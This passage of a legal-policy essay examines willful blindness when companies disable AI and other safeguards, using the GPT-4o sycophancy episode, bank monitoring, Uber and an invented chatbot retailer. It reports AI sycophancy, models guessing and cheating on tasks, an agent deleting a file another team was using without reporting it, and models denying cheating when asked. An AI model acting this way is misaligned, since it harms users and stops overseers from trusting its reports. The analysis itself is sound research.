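OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the company rates a model's answers on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed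 too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

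OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday.

This is OpenAI's own account, written within a week. If it is accurate, the company knew about a general risk, had no test for it and received a vague warning. That is much weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than a record of someone removing a sycophancy test because it might delay the launch would be.

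OpenAI didn't report whether the update also made the model less willing to admit uncertainty. But ratings could easily have that effect, since in the *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* experiment, hedging lowered users' confidence.

### Retraining, instructions, displays and logs

Companies can make a product seem more certain by retraining the model, changing its instructions, or changing what its interface shows. They can also stop collecting evidence of its errors. These changes differ in how they affect errors and who can find out about those errors.

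| Change | Who usually makes it | Effect on errors | Who loses information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model to answer more often | The developer, or a deployer that may fine-tune | Can add right answers, wrong answers or both | Users, and also the company if it doesn't test the new version |
| Telling the model to answer or not to hedge | Usually the deployer | Can add many wrong answers at once | Users, and also the company if it relied on the model's stated doubts |
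| Hiding a confidence signal | Whoever controls the screen, usually the deployer | None on the answers, though users may act on more wrong ones | Only users, if the company keeps recording the signal |
| Turning off a monitor or log | Whichever company runs it | None at first, but errors are harder to find and fix | The company, since users seldom see logs |

Instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 4,326 factual questions, first without any instruction about scoring. It answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. They then told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. Non-answers fell to 1.5%, while correct answers rose to 21.8% and incorrect answers to 76.7%, which is nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right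 one.

The same instruction hardly changed o4-mini, which was already guessing at almost everything. A deployer that writes "always give a definite answer" therefore can't predict how much damage the instruction will do without testing it on the model it uses. It can do this without much difficulty by asking the model the same questions with and without the instruction.

Instructions can also reduce bad behavior. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no instruction against it to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even with that instruction, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. A company that deletes such an instruction because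 it slows the agent down is probably making cheating more likely, but for some models the instruction may have had no effect or even increased cheating.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answers are accurate. A developer might therefore still be able to measure uncertainty in a model that no longer expresses any after retraining. Most deployers buy access to a model over the internet, so they can't see that activity and would have to check its answers against a reliable source.

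These changes also interact. Suppose the retailer keeps a log that counts answers containing "I am not sure", and then tells the model never to use such phrases. The count drops to zero, and a manager who looks only at the log might honestly think the model has improved, although the instruction has just removed the phrase that the log counts.

### How often current models guess and cheat

The best models now have far more factual knowledge than those of a year ago, but they still guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and unanswered questions count as zero. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with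 a score of 67. The real gain is larger, because the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

Artificial Analysis calls this last proportion the hallucination rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, at 8%. Small models have less knowledge, but as OpenAI points out, it can be easier for them to recognize their limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

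A company can advertise a low hallucination rate for a model that rarely has the answer, or high accuracy for a model that guesses when it lacks the answer. A buyer who wants to know how many customers will get wrong answers needs the share of all answers that are wrong, preferably measured on questions like those its customers ask.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another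 team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The 20 models cheated at widely different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A deployer's own tasks and instructions might produce quite different rates, so these numbers don't predict how often a given product will cheat. But the rates are public, and a company choosing an agent can look them up in a few minutes.

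Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents in actual use. It used a language model to sort them, labeling 43.4% as overeagerness and rating 3.4% of all incidents as severe. The complaints are unverified, and they don't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They do show that people complain about overeagerness where developers can read it, including on the software site GitHub.

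### What the records show

Changes to a model usually produce records. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a review with automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. Each step can produce scores or notes, and someone then has to decide whether to launch. In a lawsuit, those records could show who had doubts, how specific the doubts were and what the company did about them.

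At the time of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. A company in that position may have bad results on file that nobody had to act on. OpenAI later promised to treat hallucination, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, and to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. If it keeps that promise, there should be a record of any decision to launch despite a bad result.

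A deployer's change history for a model's instructions can show who added a line and when. Its sales experiments can show what it hoped to gain by hiding a notice, and customer complaints may show when it first heard about wrong answers.

Companies often publish much less. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the GPT-4o update had said too little. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing GPT-6 Astra to show that the post first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points between test runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. An outside specialist told Forlini that late changes are not unusual. Two Stanford researchers complained that the model's technical report didn't include the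 number of questions in the hallucination test. Only OpenAI's internal records could show why the published figure changed.

A record that someone tuned a model to answer more often doesn't prove a bad motive. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a model that declines most questions isn't much use. Reducing errors can also mean fewer correct answers. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Judging from their scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Right answers from xAI's Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%. A product manager could reject this method to avoid depriving customers of correct answers.

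The records may still show whether the team considered wrong answers as well as refusals. A team that wants fewer needless refusals can sample the questions its model used to decline and check how many of the new answers are wrong. If nobody thought of this, the team may just have been careless. The company would find it much harder to explain an email in which an engineer proposes the check and a manager replies that the company is better off not having the results.

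## Earlier cases of companies turning down automated safeguards

In 2012, U.S. Bank stopped a test because the results kept showing that its money-laundering monitor missed suspicious transactions, and the employee who wrote the minutes recorded a different reason. Authorities also investigated TD Bank, Uber and an Australian vocational college after they switched off or weakened a safeguard. None of these cases involves a language model, but the companies' decisions were much like the ones AI companies make about monitors, filters and approval steps.

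### U.S. Bancorp

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to run an anti-money-laundering program and to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime. U.S. Bank, a subsidiary of U.S. Bancorp, searched for such transactions with a program called SearchSpace. One tool scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, and 22 rules called queries checked for particular warning signs. Both produced alerts for investigators to review.

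In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, U.S. Bancorp admitted that it had decided in advance how many alerts it would get. The software's vendor had originally recommended a fixed number. But the bank cut the number of scored alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it was growing, and it also capped the six busiest queries. In its memos, the bank usually explained the cuts as a way to free investigators for the queries, which found more. In other documents, from as early as 2005, it admitted that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. In June 2013 its wire-transfer queries flagged over 57,000 customers, some of them perhaps twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

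The bank knew from its own tests that it was missing suspicious activity. From at least 2007, investigators reviewed samples of alerts that fell just below the cutoff. In December 2009, the officer who ran the program told the chief compliance officer in a memo that 17 of 47 such items had led to a suspicious activity report. (The memo gives this as 26%, but it is 36%.) He wrote that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and asked again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators. By November 2011, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts were leading to reports, depending on the query. The bank stopped the testing in about April 2012.

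The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers caught by the testing would eventually cross the threshold and get a review anyway. But in the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had crossed. The employee who kept the minutes left out the real reason, partly because he knew the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them.

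When a new officer ordered an end to the cap on scored alerts, staff replaced it in February 2013 with a score cutoff chosen to produce about the same number. Anyone who looked only at the settings would have seen that the cap was gone, but not that the cutoff was meant to have the same effect. After the change, the bank got between 380 and 610 alerts a month.

Stopping the tests is a very clear example of a deliberate action to avoid knowledge. But by then the people involved had years of results, so they *knew* the bank was failing to report suspicious transactions. The two-part test from *Global-Tech* would matter more for what they didn't learn afterward, such as how many reports the bank missed in 2013.

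In February 2018, federal prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies: willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program and willfully failing to report Scott Tucker, a payday lender who had moved the proceeds of an illegal lending scheme through the bank.

"Willfully" means different things in the criminal and civil parts of the Bank Secrecy Act. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a gambler who split up cash payments to avoid a bank's reporting requirement could be criminally punished only if he knew his conduct was unlawful. Congress later dropped the willfulness requirement for splitting payments but kept it for failing to run an anti-money-laundering program. Prosecutors would have had decent evidence of willfulness against U.S. Bancorp, because an OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials that they would get in trouble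 for limiting monitoring to what their staff could handle.

The civil standard is much lower. FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau, explains in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that it needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, and that it is using "willfulness" only in this civil sense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) supports that reading by citing a 2007 Supreme Court decision, which said that willfulness as a condition of civil liability generally covers reckless violations too. A regulator who can prove recklessness therefore does not need to prove willful blindness.

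No court had to apply either standard, because the bank settled. Under the deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Bancorp*, 2018), prosecutors filed the charges but put the case on hold for two years and promised to seek dismissal if the company complied. U.S. Bancorp admitted the facts, agreed not to contradict them later, and had to report on its reforms every six months. The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution.

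According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the company also paid $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty to the OCC, and FinCEN's settlement added $70 million.

The bank later reviewed about six months of transactions for each of its faulty practices. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million.

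### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, used similar software but excluded most of its transactions. From about 2011, it did not monitor domestic clearinghouse payments (the electronic transfers behind most direct deposits and bill payments), most checks, or transfers between accounts at the bank.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, 92% of TD's transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, a gap of about $18.3 trillion. "Volume" here means the number of transactions, 14.6 billion of them. By value, the unmonitored share was 74%, according to the department's *Statement Of Facts*, so the transactions TD monitored were about four times as large on average as the ones it didn't. Most of the $18.3 trillion was presumably ordinary money, since the three laundering networks described in the case moved about $671 million through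 the bank.

TD had also switched off rules that would have caught some of this. In about 2011 it suspended several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them, but didn't do so until late 2022. In the meantime one network deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single business account without setting off an alert. One of the suspended rules would have produced about 161 alerts on that account, and 271 on accounts that another network controlled.

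Sometimes the monitoring existed but could hardly ever trigger an alert. In 2020, TD applied two of its wire-transfer rules to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. The rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD limited those customers to $10,000 of Zelle activity in any 30 days. In July 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle under these rules.

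Money was the main reason for the gaps. Departmental budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year, a policy executives called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its U.S. anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose about 26%. At a 2019 budget meeting, executives listed postponing monitoring projects among "opportunities to reduce expenses". The bank also dropped proposals to restrict suspicious cash withdrawals in Colombia, partly because the restrictions might hurt the "customer experience".

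People at TD knew about the gaps for years. After a risk assessment in 2012, employees proposed monitoring clearinghouse payments, but an executive rejected the idea. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020 and also failed. A branch employee who saw that a customer's network had bought more than $1 million of official checks with cash in a day asked a colleague how that was not money laundering, and the colleague answered, "oh it 100% is".

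Some of the ignorance at TD was less deliberate. Throughout 2020, the executive in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance received reports that singled out the same network's check purchases. She said she hadn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. If her account is true, she was careless, but it doesn't suggest that she was trying not to find out.

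TD's conduct after February 2018 is harder to excuse. That month, its compliance executives discussed a Justice Department case against another American bank. The *Statement Of Facts* does not name the bank, but the month and the facts match U.S. Bancorp. The same executive assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike that bank, did a lot of testing below the threshold of each of its rules. In fact, TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of 2018, and from then until 2022 it tested one rule out of about 40. Once a case like U.S. Bancorp is public, other companies in the industry can no longer say they didn't realize what such tests were for.

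In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024) charged the bank's American holding company with causing failures to maintain an effective program and to file accurate reports on large cash transactions. The bank itself faced a conspiracy charge that covered similar failures and money laundering. Both companies pleaded guilty and agreed to a fine of about $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of about $452 million and an independent monitor. Regulators' penalties brought the total to $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

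### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo had equipped it with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both were off at the time.

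Uber had arranged for Volvo's systems to shut down whenever its own system was driving, and Volvo had made this possible. Both companies gave the same explanation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. This is a much better reason than saving on investigators. But after the crash Uber did make Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, so engineers could evidently solve the conflict.

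Uber deliberately designed its own system to hold off hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the system checked that the hazard was real or the human driver took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system gave the driver no alert during that second. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

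The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before responding, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

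Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking turned on. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed, and it had an interest in the result. Still, the NTSB concluded that turning off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk.

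Uber relied on the human driver to make up for this. Yet less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The remaining driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. A camera filmed her, but Uber rarely reviewed such footage.

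The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Failing to recognize a risk in this way is close to the definition of negligence. To show willful blindness, a prosecutor would look for evidence that someone at Uber suspected drivers were on their phones and chose not to look at the videos. The NTSB made no such finding. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. NTSB reports do not assign legal fault, and a federal statute bars their use as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

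The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote in a letter of March 4 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Polk may have thought that Uber's state of mind was too hard to prove or that the driver was the real cause, or she may have had another reason.

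Fortune reported in March 2019 that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program. Polk sent the case against Vasquez back to the local prosecutors, and a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez, whom Uber had put in the car to catch its software's mistakes, was the only person convicted over the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

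### Productivity Partners

The Australian case is the only one of the four in which judges decided whether turning off a safeguard broke the law. Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses online. Many students paid with government loans, which they owed if they were still enrolled on a certain date, even if they had done no work. The college recruited students through agents who earned commissions. It knew from experience that recruiting this way risked agents misleading people into enrolling and people signing up for courses they had no realistic chance of completing.

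The college had two safeguards against this. Its staff phoned new students to check that they understood the course and the debt and really wanted to enroll. The college also withdrew students who had shown no sign of taking part, before they became liable for fees. In September 2015, with revenue falling, it dropped both. Students now called the college themselves, often with the agent beside them, and inactive students stayed enrolled unless they asked to leave. Enrollments and revenue rose sharply.

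The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued under a statute's civil ban on "unconscionable" business conduct, meaning conduct that falls far below society's accepted standards. Courts judge this by looking at all the circumstances. The ACCC could attack the college's enrollment system as a whole, without proving its case student by student. The trial judge held that the college had acted unconscionably. To make more money, it had removed protections against risks it knew about, at the expense of students and taxpayers. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, unanimously rejected the college's appeal.

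The High Court also had to decide what an individual executive must know to be liable. Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, from November 2015, acting chief executive of the college. The ACCC alleged that he was "knowingly concerned" in the college's conduct. The court held that Wills had to have actual knowledge of the essential facts, which were the risks, the safeguards that reduced them, and the removal of those safeguards to increase profits. It rejected his argument that he also had to know that the conduct was unconscionable, or at least that it fell below the standards that made it so. He did not have to agree with the court's judgment of the facts, because otherwise an executive could use a poor sense of right and wrong as a defense.

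The decision did not otherwise relax the knowledge requirement. An executive who had never heard of the risks or the safeguards would have had a much better case than Wills.

### What made the difference

The four companies removed different kinds of protection, and the authorities had to prove very different things about them.

| Case | What the company weakened | Mental state the law required | Who decided |
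|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | Warning safeguards: alerts, and the tests that checked them | Willfulness, which the civil rules let recklessness satisfy | Prosecutors and the company, by agreement |
| TD Bank | Warning safeguards: monitoring rules and their coverage | Willfulness for the monitoring failures | The companies, by pleading guilty |
| Uber | A collision warning and a blocking safeguard, the brakes | Recklessness or criminal negligence, for the usual homicide charges | A prosecutor, who declined to charge Uber |
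| Productivity Partners | A check on new students and a block on unwanted debts | No fixed mental state for the college; actual knowledge of the facts for Wills | Courts, after a trial and two appeals |

The banks had a legal duty to monitor transactions, so inadequate monitoring could itself be a crime. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at U.S. Bank knew a particular transfer was illicit. They needed evidence about the monitoring program and the people who ran it, and they found plenty of it in the banks' own memos.

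Prosecutors in the Uber case could not charge the company with testing automated cars without an adequate safety program, because Arizona had no such offense. The NTSB found that there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and that Arizona did not review the safety of a test program before it began. Prosecutors were left with general crimes such as manslaughter, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and negligent homicide. To convict Uber, they would have had to show that a decision about braking software caused a woman's death, despite the distracted driver's role. If testing without an adequate safety program had been a crime, the missing risk assessments and unwatched videos would have been direct evidence of it. Whether an AI company has a comparable duty to monitor its models depends on the newer statutes written for AI.

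The authorities had little need to prove willful blindness in the three cases they won or settled, because the people who weakened the safeguards already knew why the safeguards mattered. This is probably common, since a company usually learns that a monitor is inconvenient from its reports. The doctrine would be more useful against a company that turned off its monitor early, before it had much to report, but it would then be harder to prove that the company believed wrongdoing was highly probable.

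The American outcomes are also weak as precedent. A settlement shows what a company would accept to avoid a trial, and the U.S. Bancorp agreement states that it "is not intended as precedent for other cases". TD was convicted on a guilty plea, so no one argued to a judge that leaving clearinghouse payments unmonitored fell short of a willful violation. Polk's letter does not bind other prosecutors. *Productivity Partners* is the only ruling here that later courts must follow, and it binds only Australian courts.

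## Applying the test to a disabled AI safeguard

No judge applied the two-part test from *Global-Tech* to any of those four companies, so the camping retailer serves as the example here. In this example, one manager makes every decision about the chatbot, so there is no dispute over whose knowledge counts as the retailer's, and an invented statute makes it a crime to knowingly give customers false safety information. A prosecutor would have to work out which fact the manager had to know, how probable she thought it was, and what she did to avoid confirming it.

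### Which fact she had to know

Everyone who runs a language model knows that it makes mistakes, so knowing that can't be enough to meet the test. Suppose the chatbot gives 200,000 answers a month and 4% of them are wrong. The manager can be confident that there will be about 8,000 wrong answers a month, but she can't say in advance which ones they will be. This is statistical knowledge, which means knowing that some share of cases will cause harm without knowing which ones.

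Whether something is "highly probable" then depends on how the prosecutor describes it. The figures below apply only if one error doesn't make another more likely.

| The fact | Its probability |
|---|---|
| The next answer is wrong | 4% |
| At least one of the next 17 answers is wrong | Just over 50% |
| At least one of the next 100 answers is wrong | 98% |
| At least one answer this month is wrong | Practically 100% |

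The manager has the same information in every row. Under the invented statute, the relevant fact is that the answer about the heater in the van was false. If she knew only the overall error rate, she would have put the chance that the answer was false at 4%. Judge Kozinski answered the FedEx example in *Heredia* the same way.

Simons, the critic of willful blindness, addressed this problem in an earlier article, *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver who speeds through an intersection, almost certain of hitting a pedestrian, knowingly injures that person. A company that starts a large construction project may be just as certain that some workers will get hurt, but people don't ordinarily think of it as knowingly injuring them. Simons defends that distinction, with qualifications.

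One good reason not to add up cases is that doing so makes guilt depend on a company's size. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 injures somebody. The retailer should expect nine or ten injuries a year and can be practically certain of at least one. A smaller shop with the same chatbot and 2,000 answers a month should expect about one injury every ten years. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, only the retailer would be knowingly injuring people, even though each answer is equally safe.

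The law professor Epstein made a similar point about cars in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980). Civil courts tell manufacturers to weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent. A manufacturer that does this properly still knows that some people will die in accidents it could have prevented, and it isn't liable for those deaths.

The contrary view is that it shouldn't matter whether anyone can name the victim. Epstein himself says that if Ford's directors had ordered workers to put bombs in cars, set to go off after 10,000 miles, it would be "a simple case of murder". Nobody could have predicted who would be driving. Removing a safeguard is also a single decision, and the company can estimate its effect. If the removal raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, it adds about 6,000 wrong answers a month.

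This view is right about the bombs, but mostly because nobody has a good reason to put a bomb in a car, as people do for building skyscrapers or answering customers' questions. A court would probably not treat a general error rate as knowledge that a particular answer was false, and would instead ask whether the risk was justified, which is a question about recklessness.

The company is in a much weaker position if it can tell the bad answers from the good ones. Suppose the notice "I am not sure about this" appeared on 10,000 answers a month, and 6,000 of those were wrong. An answer with the notice then had a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with about 1% for an answer without it. A good warning safeguard therefore gives the company something close to knowledge about particular answers, rather than only statistical knowledge. The flagged answers are like the packages leaking white powder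 in Kozinski's example.

### What she believed and what she did

The 60% figure counts against the manager only if she had some idea of it. A court asks what she believed, so if she had seen only sales figures, it doesn't matter how often the answers were wrong. Useful evidence would be fairly ordinary, such as a report attached to an email she answered or an access log entry for a dashboard she opened. If Simons is right that a "high probability" means more than 50%, a manager who thought one flagged answer in five was wrong would be reckless at most.

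It also matters when the suspicion arose. Heredia claimed that her suspicions began too late for her to leave the highway and avoid the checkpoint. A manager might similarly say that she turned off a monitor for harmless reasons and began to worry later. But the manager can turn the monitor back on at any time. She would have trouble explaining why she left it off, although a prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that leaving it off was a deliberate action.

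Turning off a monitor is certainly a deliberate action, which gives the prosecution a better case than it has against couriers who merely asked no questions. But the action must also be a way "to avoid learning" the fact, and removing a safeguard often has nothing to do with learning anything.

### Four decisions about the heater answers

Suppose the retailer pays for a monitor that compares the chatbot's answers with the product manuals. Its first weekly report marks 14 of 20 answers about heaters in closed spaces as probably wrong. An analyst offers to check the 14 by hand that afternoon. The manager tells him not to bother and turns off the monitor.

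This is the strongest case for willful blindness. The report gave her strong grounds to believe that the chatbot's advice about heaters in closed spaces was usually wrong, but she hadn't confirmed it, because the monitor might have been misreading the manuals. She then did two things that kept her from finding out. If the jury finds that she believed the report, she meets both requirements for later answers to the same kind of question, including the one to the customer in the van.

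If the analyst had finished his check and shown her the results, she would have known, like the people at U.S. Bank who had years of test results when they stopped testing. Willful blindness therefore covers a fairly narrow period, after the results become alarming and before they are conclusive.

Suppose the retailer has no monitor but has a rule that makes the chatbot refuse heater questions and pass them to a human. Before removing the rule, the retailer tests the chatbot on 100 heater questions without it. Thirty answers are wrong, and five of those say it is safe to run a gas heater overnight in a closed van. The manager reads the results and removes the rule anyway, because human agents are expensive.

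Willful blindness doesn't apply because she hasn't avoided learning anything. She knows that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about heaters, which is enough for any crime that depends on that fact. The invented statute is harder to satisfy because each heater answer had only a 30% chance of being false. With the poisoning, she knowingly took a serious risk to save money, which is recklessness unless she was practically certain that someone would get hurt.

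In a different version, the retailer hides the notice from customers but leaves it on its support staff's screens. The customer in the van sees a confident answer, but the manager looking at the same conversation sees the notice, "I am not sure about this."

Here the retailer has hidden the warning from the customer but can still see it. If the manager knows that most flagged answers are wrong, she would probably count as knowing that this one was false under the Model Penal Code, because she was aware of a high probability that it was. *Global-Tech* also requires an effort to avoid confirming the fact, and hiding the notice from someone else doesn't meet that requirement. But she certainly knew that the retailer was withholding its doubts from customers, which suggests a claim for deception. If the notice appears on the staff's screen and nobody ever looks at it, the case is more like one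 where the company never ran a test.

The decision not to test is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose the retailer launches the chatbot without testing it on heater questions. If the manager never thought about heaters, she is at most negligent. If she had read several complaints about dangerous heater advice, believed them and still ordered no test, American judges could disagree about whether she did anything "deliberate", as they did about couriers who failed to ask. A Canadian court could convict her more easily if she declined to test because she didn't want to know. If the test was on the launch plan and she crossed it out, the prosecutor can point to that as an action.

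A missing test can also support a charge of recklessness. Epstein thought the Pinto prosecution should never have happened, but he accepted that a jury could find reckless disregard if Ford had refused to run any safety tests "out of utter indifference for its customers' safety". OpenAI ran many other tests on the GPT-4o update, so its failure to test for sycophancy was much less serious.

### Scoring how easily a company could have found out

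A jury would want to know how hard it would have been for the manager to find out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure this. The paper treats a company's databases, search tools and AI models as extensions of its mind, so that what the company knows depends on how quickly and reliably it can get an answer from them. Perrier calls any procedure for getting an answer a "pipeline" and scores it from 0 to 1:

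score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

*T* is the expected time or cost of running the pipeline, and *τ* is a reference time that somebody has to choose for the context. The total error, *e*, combines the error rates for retrieving information (*r*), generating an answer from it (*g*) and verifying that answer (*v*):

*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

The company's score for a fact is the score of the best pipeline available to it. Perrier would say the company had actual knowledge if it ran a pipeline that scores above a suitable threshold, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but didn't. Constructive knowledge means the law treats the company as having known because it should have found out. Perrier would find evidence of willful blindness if the company deliberately declined to run a cheap pipeline with a score close to 1, or set up its systems so that the pipeline wouldn't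 run.

The retailer could check a sample of heater answers against the manuals in about two hours. With a reference time of 40 hours, a retrieval error of 2%, no generation error and a verification error of 5%, the total error is 6.9% and the score is 0.89, well above the threshold of 0.7 in Perrier's simulation. But with a reference time of two hours, the score falls to 0.47 and the retailer no longer has constructive knowledge. The law does not specify which reference time a judge should use.

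The simulation, which compares two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents, shows that the test can produce odd results. In one task, the company with old-fashioned keyword search found what it needed in 5.9 seconds without any errors, so it was plainly able to know the fact. Yet it scored only 0.63, below the threshold, because the scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds.

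A more serious problem is that the formulas have no term for what anyone believed. They measure how easily a company could check a fact, not how probable the company thought it was. The retailer could easily check thousands of things about its chatbot, and it isn't willfully blind to all of them. Perrier's written definition of willful blindness requires awareness of a high probability, and the examples include that awareness. In one, a regulator tells a financial firm that certain transaction patterns strongly suggest sanctions evasion. A query for those patterns would take seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit. The regulator's notice makes this a convincing case of willful blindness, but the formulas would give the query the same score without it.

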